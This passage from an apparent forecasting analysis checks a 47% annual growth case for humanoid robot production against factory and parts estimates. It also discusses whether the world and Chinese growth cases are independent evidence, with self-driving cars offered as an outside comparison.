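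Estimates of factories and parts provide a similar check on the 47% case. Suppose makers reached 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière find plausible after a surge in demand, and then raised output by 47% a year. They would make about 90 to 180 million from 2031 to 2035. That would bring the total to around 100 million or more, but probably not to 236 million. A forecaster who trusts these estimates could keep the case's weight and lower its outcome.

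The world and Chinese cases are not independent evidence, because China accounts for much of the world's growth since 2014. A third case from the same boom would add little. A case from outside robotics, such as self-driving cars, which took two decades, might add more. It would suggest a long delay followed by fast growth, which no constant growth rate can represent.
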